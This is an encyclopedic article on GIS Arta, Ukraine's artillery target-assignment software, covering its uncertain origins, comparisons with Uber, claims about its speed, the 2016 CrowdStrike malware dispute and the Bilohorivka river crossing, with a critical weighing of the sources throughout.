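# GIS Arta: Ukraine's software for assigning artillery targets

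## Where GIS Arta came from and how widely it is used

GIS Arta is a Ukrainian military program that collects reports of targets and offers the targets to artillery units able to fire on them. New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023), a blog post from a Washington think tank, gives the full name as Geographic Information System Art for Artillery. A geographic information system is software that stores, displays and works with data tied to places on a map. The reports come from drones, soldiers with phones, radars that trace enemy shells back to the gun, and satellite pictures. Soldiers use the program on a phone, tablet or laptop.

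On 14 May 2022, in the third month of Russia's full-scale invasion, The Times of London compared GIS Arta to Uber. Kim's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, which retold the Times report for a Korean newspaper, explains that the software pairs a target with a nearby weapon, much as the taxi app pairs a passenger with a nearby driver. The label "Uber for artillery" stuck, and the developers use it themselves, according to *Říká se mu „dělostřelecký Uber“. Tento systém pomáhá porážet Rusy*, a Czech article on techsvet.cz that summarises both The Times and the developers' website.

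Descriptions differ on what a unit receives. Asia Times called GIS Arta an Android app in July 2022. The same month, Kobzan (2022) described it as an automated command and control system in *GIS for the Armed Forces of Ukraine. Two Components of Victory*. Kobzan, a university lecturer in Kharkiv who was serving in the army, listed among its parts a built-in GPS receiver, a terrain model with heights, and components that withstand water, dust and knocks. The list came from an entry kept by an association of Ukrainian arms makers. Because it includes hardware, GIS Arta's makers probably offered equipment along with the software at some point.

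The early versions seem not to have used artificial intelligence, in the sense of machine learning. Bondar (2024), in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, writes that the volunteer-built Ukrainian systems of 2014 to 2022 used modern data and software techniques but no machine learning.

### How a fire mission works

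Artillery crews mostly fire at targets they cannot see, so somebody else has to find each target and tell them where it is. A fire mission is an order for a particular artillery unit to fire at a particular target, and it involves several people.

Assigning a target begins when a forward observer (a soldier who finds targets) or the pilot of a reconnaissance drone reports the target's position to a command post. Someone there compares the report with other information, decides whether the target is worth the shells, and picks a unit to fire. In the 43rd Separate Artillery Brigade, an analyst collects and studies data from drones and from Delta, the Ministry of Defence's shared digital map of friendly and enemy forces, according to the Ukrainian Ground Forces' recruitment notice *Artillery Reconnaissance Command Post Analyst*.

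Fire-control software then calculates the direction and elevation of the barrel from the positions of the gun and target, the difference in height between them, the ammunition and the weather. Each crew receives the result as two numbers, one for direction and one for elevation. Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery staff officer and programmer, recalled in Noosphere's *ArtOS Software Protecting National Security* (2016) that Ukrainian officers used to do this calculation themselves. *Military Situation Awareness* (Putrenko and Pashynska, 2024), a survey of Ukrainian military software, reports that working out the settings for three tanks firing at targets out of sight takes 20 to 25 minutes by hand, and 5 to 7 minutes with a tablet program called Bronia.

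Ukraine's Ground Forces say in *Gun Layer*, another recruitment notice, that a soldier called the layer sets those numbers on the gun's aiming mechanism and the crew fires on the commander's orders. The observer reports where the shell lands, and the crew corrects its aim.

A faster calculator helps with only one of these steps. Much of the delay can come from the route a report takes through the army. In the Soviet practice that Ukraine inherited, Putrenko and Pashynska write, a scout passes information up to the military leadership, which decides and sends an order back down. Each level adds time, during which a target vehicle can drive away. If the enemy destroys the command post, the units below it can no longer coordinate. GIS Arta shortens this route as well as doing the calculations. It puts the target on a map that updates in real time, and a commander can send the coordinates from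 there straight to a unit in range.

### The volunteers of 2014

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, and war in the Donbas region followed that spring. Ukraine's artillery was, by Kobzan's account, mostly outdated and very slow, and many of the country's maps were old. Civilian programmers began writing software for the army, often unpaid. Bondar counts 11 new situational awareness and battlefield management systems that Ukrainian volunteers and technology workers brought into the army between 2014 and 2022. Most had no official approval. Their developers talked directly with soldiers at the front and generally built what the soldiers asked for.

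There was room for them because the state's own command system, Dzvin, ran into trouble. The Ministry of Defence ordered it in 2016, but Putrenko and Pashynska report that the project froze in 2021 after disputes over cost, time and ownership. Bondar writes that the army officially introduced Dzvin in 2022, but that officers told CSIS it was functionally irrelevant.

Putrenko and Pashynska write that development of GIS Arta started in 2014. Kobzan says the army has used it since that year, and techsvet.cz gives the month as May. If May is right, the programmers either had a usable version within about three months of the seizure of Crimea or had started before it. Three months would be quick, though a first version can be very simple.

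The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. Kobzan relied on the arms makers' entry, and techsvet.cz relied on the developers' website and The Times, so both dates may come from the developers. Putrenko and Pashynska's dates may also be unreliable. They date the start of Ukrop, an older artillery calculator by Sherstyuk, to 2009, but according to ArtOS (2017), a page from one of his later projects, he had been developing software for only five years by October 2017. The best available date for GIS Arta is 2014, but no document or user's account from the time supports it.

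### Who wrote it

The sources directly contradict each other about GIS Arta's origin. According to a New America post, Sherstyuk was an artillery officer in 2013 when he wrote ArtOS in his spare time, a calculator that worked out firing solutions from ranges and weather. A smartphone version became popular with gun crews. When Russia invaded Crimea, Sherstyuk withdrew it from the Android app store and the army began to distribute it officially. The post concludes that GIS Arta "evolved directly from this software".

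ArtOS almost certainly did not exist in 2013. According to Noosphere, a team at its engineering school in Dnipro built a working prototype in less than a year and showed it at a military exhibition in April 2016, which puts the start around 2015. Sherstyuk led the project's developers, engineers and mathematicians. When the team presented ArtOS again in October 2017, it said army trials were still planned for the near future. The same announcement credits Sherstyuk with Ukrop, a separate program that the army was already using.

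New America's story fits Ukrop much better. Ukrop is an Android firing calculator by the same officer, and gunners have had it since 2014, as Sherstyuk told the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua in *Ukrainian developer invested over $100,000 in MilTech applications*. (The iPhone version is called MyGun because Apple would not allow the word Ukrop.) The New America post most likely treated Ukrop and ArtOS as one program and called it GIS Arta.

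Other evidence points the same way. Putrenko and Pashynska list GIS Arta and Ukrop as two programs with different starting years. In 2018, Sherstyuk promoted a system called *ArtOS* at an arms fair in Azerbaijan, representing a company of the same name. In a 2025 interview with dev.ua, he described more than ten years of work on Ukrop, the messenger MilChat, ArtOS and the map program TacticMap, but did not mention GIS Arta.

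That omission would be surprising if Sherstyuk had developed GIS Arta, because he had good reason to mention it. By 2025 the software was famous abroad as the "Uber for artillery", and he was short of money. He had put about $100,000 of his own into TacticMap, and Brave1, the state's defence technology fund, had twice refused him a grant.

Asia Times, however, credited a volunteer team under Sherstyuk ten months before New America did. A photo caption in the same article describes GIS Arta as "based on Uber software", which mistakes the comparison for a fact and casts doubt on the article's reliability. Kobzan also cites a 2015 newspaper profile of Sherstyuk to support a claim about GIS Arta's speed, so Sherstyuk and GIS Arta were already being linked in the summer of 2022. Some early collaboration or shared code is possible, since few people in Ukraine were writing artillery software, but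 nobody has produced evidence of it.

The claim of a British connection comes from The Times. According to techsvet.cz's summary, Ukrainians developed GIS Arta in cooperation with British digital mapping companies. The summary does not name the companies or describe their role. Kobzan had complained about old maps, so the companies may only have supplied better ones, which would be compatible with any account of who wrote the code.

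The evidence about GIS Arta's origins is fairly thin. The software is Ukrainian, probably began as volunteer work, and has a website and an entry with the arms makers' association. Sherstyuk is probably not its author, and no first-hand source identifies who is.

### Fame and use

Ukrainian military officials told CSIS that another program, Kropyva, is more widely used than GIS Arta and has more effect. Bondar reports this in a single sentence, after noting the attention GIS Arta had received in the Western press. Kropyva ("nettle") is a tablet program for mapping and artillery that the volunteer group Army SOS began in 2014. It does a similar job to GIS Arta. A soldier enters a target's coordinates, and the nearest battery receives them with the aiming data. The officials are anonymous, but they had no obvious motive to promote Kropyva, which is not the ministry's own product.

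Bondar writes that 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian artillery units use Kropyva as their main fire-control system. A few months earlier, Putrenko and Pashynska gave the same range for artillerymen, not units. Bondar's links for the passage lead to a Forbes Ukraine article from July 2022, so both figures may repeat one estimate from early in the full-scale war.

Past adoption figures for artillery software have been generous. The president says in ArtOS's *Petro Poroshenko, President of Ukraine* (2017) that more than 70 percent of the country's artillery and missile forces use ArtOS, but the ArtOS team was still planning its army trials five days earlier.

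For Kropyva, though, other evidence supports the general picture. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter, summarised a May 2025 study of combat software by the Ukrainian security expert Kateryna Aniskina. According to the summary, Kropyva has hundreds of thousands of users and Delta has tens of thousands, and other development teams are trying to connect their programs to Kropyva because everybody already has it. Putrenko and Pashynska count only 10,000 installations of Kropyva up to 2023, so either the two sources are counting different things or growth was enormous. The summary also covers air defence programs and Bronia (under its English name, Armor), but not GIS Arta, for which there seems to be no public user count.

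Ukrainska Pravda's *DELTA in top-3 most popular combat system in Ukraine* (2024) reported on a Ministry of Defence survey that about 10,000 soldiers answered in Army+, the ministry's app for service members. The three most used combat systems were Delta, Kropyva and Virazh-Planshet, which tracks aircraft. Half of the respondents used such systems every day to learn about Russian forces. GIS Arta was not in the top three, but the survey covered the whole military, in which gunners are a minority, and the ministry announced only those three. A specialist artillery program could miss that list and still matter a good deal to the brigades that have it.

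Since then the ministry has backed Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 and the ministry took over in 2023. On 6 August 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, announced an order to deploy it at every level of the armed forces. The ministry's statement, *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*, calls Delta the "unified source for data exchange" and credits it with supporting strikes on more than 2,000 targets a day. Two months later the ministry reported, in *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*, that the average monthly number of new users had grown by 30 percent and the number of units using Delta by nearly 10 percent.

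Despite the order, it was unclear when full integration would come or whether Delta would become the main command system, Rozouvan wrote in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*, an article for the defence publisher Janes. Rozouvan also noted that Kropyva was still popular. Ukraine's Arms Monitor names Kropyva, Virazh and the American system ATAK among the programs that exchange data with Delta. GIS Arta is not among its examples. If the army enforces the order strictly, units will find it hard to keep using a program without such a connection.

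Sherstyuk complained to dev.ua that Delta had become a monopoly that shut out private companies, and that the state had no procedure for buying military software.

### Artillery software in 2026

New programs have still continued to appear. In April 2026 the Ukrainian company Antabos presented KRIP-A, which joins reconnaissance, command and the direct control of howitzers in one network, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026). Staff at a command post can plan a task, send it to a unit and follow its progress. The developers have also built an automated fire-control system based on KRIP-A for guns such as the Ukrainian Bohdana howitzer. They compare it with the French Caesar in Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Automated Artillery Fire Control System Based on KRIP-A System*. The gun commander runs the system from a terminal, so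 fewer people have to copy numbers between the command post and the gun.

In June the army's 7th Rapid Response Corps announced its own system, Prometheus. In *“Prometheus” brings firepower* (2026), the corps describes it as a tool for coordinating fire units in real time and tracking the ammunition they use. Coordinating fire units is close to what GIS Arta was built for. The corps's decision to develop Prometheus suggests that existing programs, including GIS Arta, did not give its commanders everything they wanted. Both announcements come from the systems' developers, and neither gives the number of units that have them.

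Altman (2026) writes in *The Evolving Role Of Ukraine's Artillery In The Age Of Drones* that drones have dethroned artillery as the "king of battle", though artillery still has a critical job. A drone crew that finds a vehicle can often destroy it with another drone instead of passing the target to an artillery battery.

NV's *The gods of war are still here*, a December 2026 report from a crew of the 26th Separate Artillery Brigade, shows the change. A few years ago the crew's five soldiers could live inside their Polish-made Krab howitzer. Now they train to shoot down attack drones with small arms, and they once spent nearly half a day shooting drones down before they got the gun away. The Krab also has its own Polish fire-control system, so crews with guns like it have less need for a separate program to do the firing calculations, although someone still has to send them targets.

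The need to train recruits also affects software design. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Some of Ukraine's artillery soldiers were TikTokers yesterday, ComBat Vision says* that ComBat Vision, another Ukrainian system dating from the Donbas war, gained a plugin in October 2026 that teaches artillery calculations visually, because the army needs gunners quickly and its recruits are less prepared.

It is unclear whether GIS Arta is still in service. The only sign from 2026 that it is comes from a conference paper by Слободянюк of Vinnytsia National Technical University, *Програмне забезпечення на полі бою* ("Software on the Battlefield"), which describes GIS Arta, Kropyva and Delta as software that Ukraine's forces use. This is weak evidence of what a battery uses today, because an academic overview can easily rest on older descriptions. No recent statement from the army or the developers settles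 the question. Some units may well still run GIS Arta, particularly those that adopted it early and trained on it, but nobody outside the army can say how many.

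## How a target report becomes a fire mission

Public descriptions of GIS Arta match on most of the steps from spotting a target to firing at it, but they differ on who chooses the gun. New America gives the fullest account, and other writers add details.

### From the sighting to the map

A drone pilot who sees an armoured vehicle at the edge of a wood has to recognise it as Russian and report where it is. A forward observer on the ground can do the same with a phone and a rangefinder. *How radars, reconnaissance and software are shaping the artillery war in Ukraine*, a June 2022 article from the market research company GlobalData, says GIS Arta can process data from drones, smartphones, rangefinders and the computers of connected artillery.

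Counter-battery radar locates unseen guns by tracing their shells. According to GlobalData, Ukraine had few of its own Zoopark-3 radars, and Western countries sent several other types in 2022. Asia Times lists American and NATO intelligence as another input to GIS Arta.

To send the report, users' devices connect to GIS Arta through military radios, mobile networks or Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, according to New America. Starlink is important because it works without the cables and phone masts that Russia can shell. Putrenko and Pashynska write that Ukraine has about 20,000 Starlink terminals and that each takes about 15 minutes to install.

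At this stage the software transmits and displays the report, and a person decides whether the object is an enemy vehicle. Kim and techsvet.cz, summarizing The Times's article, say that GIS Arta itself identifies targets, but this is probably loose wording. Asia Times writes of verifying targets visually. Kobzan lists target identification among the program's tasks but describes only up-to-date aerial photographs that help with it. Both accounts imply that a person looks at a picture.

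### Choosing the gun

Artillery units connect to the same network and mark themselves open for "jobs", as New America puts it. A user selects a target on the screen, and the program highlights the batteries within range. It also factors in which munition suits the target, so a mortar team might get soldiers in the open, for example, and an artillery unit a vehicle. The map shows its users' positions, which helps prevent friendly fire, and users can mark civilian objects on it, according to techsvet.cz.

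The next step is choosing a unit to fire, and the accounts are unclear about whether a person or the software does this. The Czech article has a commander sending the coordinates to a particular unit, but also says that GIS Arta determines which weapon is best suited. New America describes both a user choosing from a screen and an algorithm that assigns fire missions. The program probably recommends a unit and a commander confirms it, which would fit both accounts, although neither article says so outright.

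Asia Times does not mention the commander. It says GIS Arta selects the gun or rocket system and automatically sends it the coordinates. Kobzan has nearly the same sentence and lists the Asia Times article as a reference, so it is not independent confirmation.

Even in that version, a crew still loads and fires. Ukrainska Pravda reported that the newer KRIP-A system includes direct remote control of howitzers, a feature no one has described GIS Arta as having.

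A commander can also assign one target to several guns in different places. Shells from a more distant gun usually take longer to arrive, so the crews must fire at different times for the shells to land together. According to Techsvet.cz, GIS Arta can calculate when shells will hit, which is needed to time the shots.

In a May 2022 Twitter thread, preserved by Upcarta, the military commentator Trent Telenko argued that Ukrainian gunners were already working this way in the summer of 2015. A battery that fires together normally leaves a pattern of explosions resembling the layout of its guns. In videos from the Donbas, however, Telenko saw shells from very different directions landing on one spot, and photographs showed guns standing alone. Russian radar operators would then have seen single guns scattered along the front, each firing fewer than three shells, and no group large enough to justify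 a rocket salvo in reply.

This reading of the videos is plausible, but they cannot show which program coordinated the guns, or whether the crews used one at all. GlobalData, however, credits GIS Arta with making such tactics possible. It writes that Ukrainian guns could fire from several directions and move away before the Russian batteries, which fire in groups, could fire back.

### How far the Uber comparison holds

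The comparison with Uber slightly predates The Times's article of 14 May 2022. Telenko had already written that the software resembled Uber or Lyft because it assigned targets to the nearest gun, mortar, rocket launcher, drone or special forces team. *The Reason Ukraine's Use of Off-Shelf Software Is Destroying Russia's Military* (Low, 2022) republished much of Telenko's thread on 11 May.

The comparison explains the basic arrangement well. Requests and providers are scattered over a map, both change by the minute, and providers report when they are free, so nobody has to phone around to find a battery that can take the job.

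The comparison with ride-hailing works less well for the steps that follow. Someone else reports an enemy vehicle's position, and the vehicle may leave, whereas a passenger shares their own location by phone and waits there. Gun crews receive orders, so they can't turn down a mission as a driver can turn down a trip. Almost any free cab can take almost any passenger, but a gun must be within range and have the right ammunition, and every shell it fires leaves one fewer for the next target. Firing also exposes the crew to enemy radar, so a commander may sensibly decide not to fire on a target.

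Uber can also raise fares when cars are scarce, and some passengers then give up or take the bus. An army has no such price, so somebody has to decide which of two targets matters more.

Telenko and GlobalData both describe the rule as sending the job to the nearest available weapon. That is a reasonable rule, but it does not always give the best result overall. Suppose two cabs are free and two riders are waiting. These are the driving times in minutes:

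| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cab A | 2 | 3 |
| Cab B | 3 | 9 |

A dispatcher who deals with rider 1 first and sends the nearest cab will send cab A, which takes 2 minutes. That leaves cab B for rider 2, which takes 9 minutes, for a total of 11. If cab B goes to rider 1 and cab A to rider 2, each takes 3 minutes and the total falls to 6, although rider 1 waits one minute longer.

With artillery the waste can be worse. A long-range howitzer may be closest to a target that a mortar could also reach. If the howitzer takes that target, it may not be free for a second target that only it can hit.

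The dispatcher has to know about both requests at once to find the better pairing. If rider 2 calls after cab A has left, the dispatcher could not have done better with the information available. Holding requests back to compare them can give a target time to drive away. A taxi dispatcher can compare pairings by total minutes, but a commander has to weigh the importance of the target, the shells left and the danger to the crew, and people can disagree about how much each should count.

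No source found so far publishes GIS Arta's own rule for assigning weapons to targets. A New America post lists target type, position and range among the algorithm's inputs, so it probably uses more than distance. The post does not explain how the program weighs these inputs or whether it compares several targets at once. Little evidence therefore supports claims that GIS Arta finds the "optimal" weapon.

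### Is it AI?

GIS Arta probably does not use AI, if AI means machine learning. Bondar writes in the CSIS report that the volunteer systems of 2014 to 2022, as a group, did not use it, and discusses GIS Arta in the same part of the report. According to Bondar, Delta gained machine learning in 2024, when developers began adding tools that identify enemy forces in video and text. A program can highlight the guns that can reach a target without machine learning, using fixed rules and a table of ranges.

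Some later writers still call GIS Arta AI. Artificial Weapons' *GrAI-assisted Artillery (GIS Arta)*, an entry in an online catalogue, describes it as an "AI-powered" system that "autonomously assigns optimal artillery units to targets". The entry gives no source for either claim and confuses GIS Arta with Kropyva.

The entry says that people have compared GIS Arta's "AI algorithms" to Uber, which hints at where the AI label came from. New America had made that comparison using only the word "algorithm", which covers any step-by-step procedure, including sorting a list by distance. The Asia Times caption about "Uber software" had distorted the same comparison earlier, without calling the program AI. The label most likely grew out of retellings like these, none of which contains new information about the code.

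Broader definitions of "AI" include rule-based planning and optimisation. GIS Arta might qualify under these, but so would a car's route planner. The developers may also have added machine learning since 2022, though no source reports it. "Decision-support system", meaning software that informs or recommends a decision which a person then makes, is the safer description. It fits the accounts by New America and techsvet.cz, provided that a commander confirms the program's choice, but not those by Asia Times, Kobzan and Artificial Weapons, in which the program picks the gun by itself.

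### Where the process breaks

A network passes on a wrong position as quickly as a right one. Telenko describes a video from the Donbas war in which Ukrainian shells missed a Russian convoy and landed between it and a second convoy on another road. He thinks an old radar, working at extreme range, had merged the two convoys into a single target between them. If that is right, the gunners may have hit exactly the point they were given.

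The published accuracy figures matter little if the report was wrong or the vehicle has since moved. Kobzan gives 2 metres for GIS Arta, while Asia Times reports that Ukrainian artillery could hit within 18 to 75 metres of distant targets. The smaller figure may describe a position on the map and the larger one where shells land.

Old information about friendly troops is more dangerous. A patrol whose phone has lost its connection may appear on the map where it was an hour ago, or not at all. Civilian buildings are identified only if somebody has marked them, so an area that looks empty on the map may have people in it.

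Connections fail as well. According to GlobalData, Russian cyberattacks severely damaged Ukraine's network of satellite terminals early in the full-scale invasion, and Starlink then filled the gap. Telenko believed that Russia was targeting GIS Arta in particular. That seems unlikely, because Telenko offers no evidence for it and says the attack also took down terminals elsewhere in Europe. But Starlink leaves Ukraine dependent on a foreign company and Western money.

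Software design can limit the disruption from a lost connection. Putrenko and Pashynska write that Kropyva does not keep its data on central servers, and that each tablet holds only the data on positions and weapons that its user needs. GlobalData calls GIS Arta decentralised too, but does not explain how much its tablets can do without a connection.

Jamming often prevents a target report from being made, because a pilot who cannot fly a drone has no target to send. New America notes that Russian forces jammed GPS signals and blocked communication links, which made small reconnaissance drones harder to operate. Starlink resists jamming better than ordinary radio, according to Putrenko and Pashynska, but that does not help if the drone's own signals fail.

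The enemy could use any device that shows the map to get into the system. In August 2022 Russian hackers tricked a Delta user with a fake login page and gained access to two accounts. Putrenko and Pashynska report that those accounts gave access to only limited information about enemy forces in certain areas. GIS Arta's developers encrypt its map and messages. They say they can block access on all devices within ten minutes of a request, according to techsvet.cz, but someone must first notice that a phone is missing.

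GlobalData also writes, without giving details, that Russia tried and failed several times to hack GIS Arta, during the Donbas war and again after the 2022 invasion. The Donbas claim may come from a garbled account of a well-known dispute about a different program.

### The CrowdStrike report of 2016

On 22 December 2016 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced that it had found malware in an Android app for Ukrainian gunners. CrowdStrike's *Danger Close* (2016) names the file as Попр-Д30.apk. Sherstyuk had written the genuine app to help aim one weapon, the Soviet-designed D-30 howitzer. CrowdStrike said a hacking group it calls Fancy Bear had put the malware into the app and spread it on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014 through 2016. The malware could read a phone's communications and give its rough location, which might have helped Russian forces find the guns.

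The announcement got a great deal of attention because CrowdStrike had found the same family of malware, X-Agent, in the computers of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party. CrowdStrike treated the Ukrainian case as further evidence that Fancy Bear worked for Russian military intelligence.

To show how much harm the malware might have done, CrowdStrike wrote that Ukraine had lost more than 80 percent of its D-30s in two years of war. The figure came from a pro-Russian blogger's reading of data from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. The IISS told Voice of America (VOA), the American state broadcaster, that it had never attributed the drop in D-30s to combat losses. VOA's *Think Tank* quotes an IISS researcher, who said the institute had reassessed its estimates and moved some units to the airborne forces, mostly before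 the war began. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that the real losses were several times smaller and had nothing to do with hacking.

CrowdStrike issued a revised report on 23 March 2017. According to VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017), the company lowered its estimate of D-30 losses from 80 percent to between 15 and 20 percent and deleted a sentence suggesting that the malware may have contributed to them. It stood by its central claim that Fancy Bear had infected the app. The announcement on CrowdStrike's website gives the new figure at the top but still has the old one further down.

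Later summaries also mix the two versions. *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)*, a reference entry from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, gives the revised figure for the D-30. It also includes the claim that Ukraine lost about half of all its artillery, citing a 2016 article about CrowdStrike's original report.

An infected copy of the app very likely existed. SecurityWeek's *Experts Doubt Russia Used Malware to Track Ukrainian Troops* reports that CrySyS, a Hungarian security laboratory, also analysed the malware and found similarities to earlier versions of X-Agent, but warned that somebody could fake them. Jeffrey Carr, a cyberwarfare consultant, pointed out that people outside Russia had obtained X-Agent's source code. This weakens the case that Fancy Bear was responsible, although few others seem to have had a reason to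 infect a Ukrainian gunnery app.

There is much less evidence that the malware reached soldiers or helped anyone find a gun. Sherstyuk called the report "delusional" and said that he personally oversaw the activation of every installation, but an altered copy might not have needed his approval. *Eine App für die Artillerie?* (2016), on the German defence blog Augen geradeaus, quotes Carr's objections that the app had no way to send or receive data and that the malware did not ask for a GPS position. The first objection is weak, because the malware could have used the phone's own connection. The second is stronger, because without GPS the malware could get only a rough location from nearby phone masts. Carr doubted that this was enough to track anyone, especially with Ukraine's poor coverage.

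CrowdStrike's announcement does not mention GIS Arta. Telenko made the connection in a thread in May 2022, where he wrote that Sherstyuk created GIS Arta and that CrowdStrike had claimed the Russians hacked "GIS Arta". Telenko was defending the program, and argued that the false story had led Western intelligence agencies to ignore it. He gave no evidence for that, but the thread reached a wide audience within days, just as The Times was making GIS Arta famous. Carr's objection that the hacked app could not send or receive data should have prevented the mix-up, because GIS Arta exists to pass targets from one user to another.

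## How fast it is and what it did in battle

GIS Arta's reputation rests mainly on speed. The usual claim is that it cut a 20-minute job to a minute or two, or even less. Most sources give the same 20-minute figure for the older process, but they begin and end the timing at different points, and none explains who did the timing or how often.

### Where the figures come from

A few days before The Times published its figure, Telenko wrote in the thread that Low republished that GIS Arta had cut the time from a request for fire to firing from 20 minutes to 30 seconds. He gave no source, but linked to an older article about Ukrainian programmers. That article, like the 2015 profile that Kobzan cited, may have been about Sherstyuk's firing calculator, Ukrop. If so, the 30 seconds may originally have been the time a tablet needs to work out how to aim a gun, which is a much smaller job than getting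 a target to the right battery.

The Times then reported that the time had fallen from 20 minutes to one or two. Kim, retelling the article, counts from when the army receives the enemy's location to when the attack starts. Techsvet.cz just calls it the targeting time. The Times quoted two of the developers, so the figure probably came from them.

Asia Times gave 30 to 45 seconds as the "time to fire", compared with 20 minutes to enter coordinates into a gun and fire it. The article had appeared by 5 July 2022, when Isegoria's blog post *No Western artillery system is as capable* (2022) quoted it. Ten months later, New America gave the same range as the shortest time from "target acquisition to fire mission". New America's interval ends when a unit gets its order, whereas the Asia Times interval ends when the gun fires. The matching range suggests that New America took the number from Asia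 Times or from a shared source and changed what it measured.

None of these figures can include the flight time of a long-range shot. *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that a 155 mm shell takes 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometres. Thirty seconds is a believable time for picking a highlighted battery on a screen and sending it the coordinates, if the commander has already decided to fire.

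### The NATO official's 50 seconds

*NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”* (2022), a very short Euromaidan Press news item, reports that NATO's assistant secretary-general for emerging security challenges told the publication EW in July 2022 that Ukrainian soldiers could prepare a PzH 2000 for firing in 50 seconds, while German and Dutch forces needed 20 minutes. The PzH 2000 is a German self-propelled howitzer that Ukraine had just begun to receive.

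The item does not name the software, but "Artillery Uber" suggests GIS Arta, which had been called that for two months. The military commentator Thomas Theiner wrote on Twitter in June that German, Dutch and Ukrainian specialists had adapted the howitzer's software, and that "it seems" they had also connected it to GIS Arta. *How Ukrainian Software Integration Improves Donated Weapon Accuracy* (Low, 2022) reprinted this under a summary that omits "it seems". Asia Times then wrote that Germany had "reportedly" integrated GIS Arta. All these reports of a connection may go back to Theiner's guess.

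The official may well have meant GIS Arta, but nobody has established that. "New software" is an odd description of a program from 2014 and would better fit the adapted howitzer software. The comparison is also hard to interpret. All three armies had the same gun, so most of the difference must come from how targets reached the crew and who had to approve them, or from which steps the official counted.

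### Other programs, and the Russians

Bondar reports in the CSIS study that Kropyva reduces the time between receiving orders and striking the target "by up to tenfold". This measurement starts with the order, so it excludes the wait while someone chooses a gun. Bondar (2025), in *How Ukraine’s War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield*, credits GIS Arta and Kropyva together with greatly reducing the time from detection to strike, but gives no number.

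Ukraine's Arms Monitor writes that Bronia cuts the time to engage a target from about 30 minutes to between 5 and 7. Putrenko and Pashynska give the same 5 to 7 minutes as the time to calculate the settings for three tanks. One of the two sources has probably confused the calculation time with the time for a whole engagement.

The best figure concerns Delta. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from Ukrainian command posts, cites a battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps. He said that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit's report of an enemy position and the first artillery rounds, and that it now takes three to five. He uses the system, and the interval has a clear start and end. However, this is one officer's recollection, and his unit probably also gained drones and better communications over the same years.

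| Program | Before | After | What the clock covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIS Arta | 20 min | 30 sec | Request for fire to trigger pull | Telenko, in Low |
| GIS Arta | 20 min | 1–2 min | Receiving the location to start of attack | The Times, in Kim |
| GIS Arta | 20 min | 30–45 sec | Entering coordinates and firing | Asia Times |
| GIS Arta | Not given | 30–45 sec at best | Target acquisition to fire mission | New America |
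| Not named | 20 min (German and Dutch forces) | 50 sec | Preparing a PzH 2000 to fire | Euromaidan Press |
| Kropyva | Not given | Up to ten times faster | Order to strike | Bondar |
| Bronia | 30 min | 5–7 min | Engaging a target | Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
| Delta | At least 20 min | 3–5 min | Report to first rounds | Méheut and Konovalova |

Russian units reached similar times without any of these programs. The Economist, summarising RUSI's research, reports that Russian units with their own drones struck targets within three to five minutes of detecting them, while those that relied on a higher headquarters for drones took around half an hour. Having few steps between the drone operator and the gun crew seems to matter more than using any particular app.

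### Why a twentyfold gain is not twentyfold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting a target takes 1 minute, assigning it to a gun takes 20, and aiming and loading take 3. The detection-to-fire time, from spotting the target to the first shot, is 24 minutes. If software cuts assignment to 1 minute and changes nothing else, the total falls to 5 minutes. The whole process is nearly five times faster, although an advertisement could truthfully say that assignment is twenty times faster.

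In general, if assignment takes *A* minutes, the other steps take *R*, and software makes assignment *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

(*A* + *R*) / (*A*/*k* + *R*).

With *A* = 20, *R* = 4 and *k* = 20, this gives a speedup of 24/5, or 4.8. Even instant assignment would give only 24/4, or 6. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. If the other steps took 20 minutes because the crew first had to drive the gun out of hiding, the same software would cut the total only from 40 minutes to 21.

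How much the saved time helps depends on the target. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes and 2.5 kilometres in 5, so a shell aimed at its old position misses either way. A bunker doesn't move, so a shell can hit it after either delay. The shorter delay helps against targets that stop for between 5 and 20 minutes, such as a mortar crew that fires and leaves or a truck that is unloading.

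### The crossing at Bilohorivka

The Times linked GIS Arta to a battle in May 2022, when Russian troops tried to cross the Siverskyi Donets river near the village of Bilohorivka, hoping to encircle the Ukrainians in Lysychansk and Sievierodonetsk. The most detailed account comes from a man who posted on Twitter as Maxim and said he was a Ukrainian bomb-disposal officer. The War Zone retells his account in *Debacle On The Donets* but could not verify it.

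Maxim scouted the bank on 7 May and picked the place where he expected a pontoon bridge. The river was 80 metres wide there, so the Russians would need eight bridge sections, motorboats to work against the current, and at least two hours. He told the unit watching that stretch to listen for engines. Smoke and fog hid the river early on 8 May, but the soldiers heard motorboats where he had predicted, and through his drone he watched the Russians build the bridge. The artillery was ready and opened fire about 20 minutes after a reconnaissance unit confirmed the bridge. Aircraft joined in. After a day of fighting, the bridge was down and 30 to 50 Russian vehicles were stuck on the Ukrainian side. Channel 24, a Ukrainian broadcaster, also reports that reconnaissance of likely crossing points began at least two days before the attack.

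The 20-minute delay does not show that GIS Arta was slow, although the software was supposed to eliminate a delay of that length. In *Russian River Crossing Failure During the Battle of the Siverskyi Donets*, Kindy (2025), a US Army major, interprets the delay as deliberate, with the Ukrainians letting vehicles collect on their bank before firing. If so, software that saved the gunners 19 minutes would have helped them little. They could also prepare their aim in advance, since they knew where the bridge would be. Kindy notes that preplanned fire and unguided shells still work against a single, predictable crossing site.

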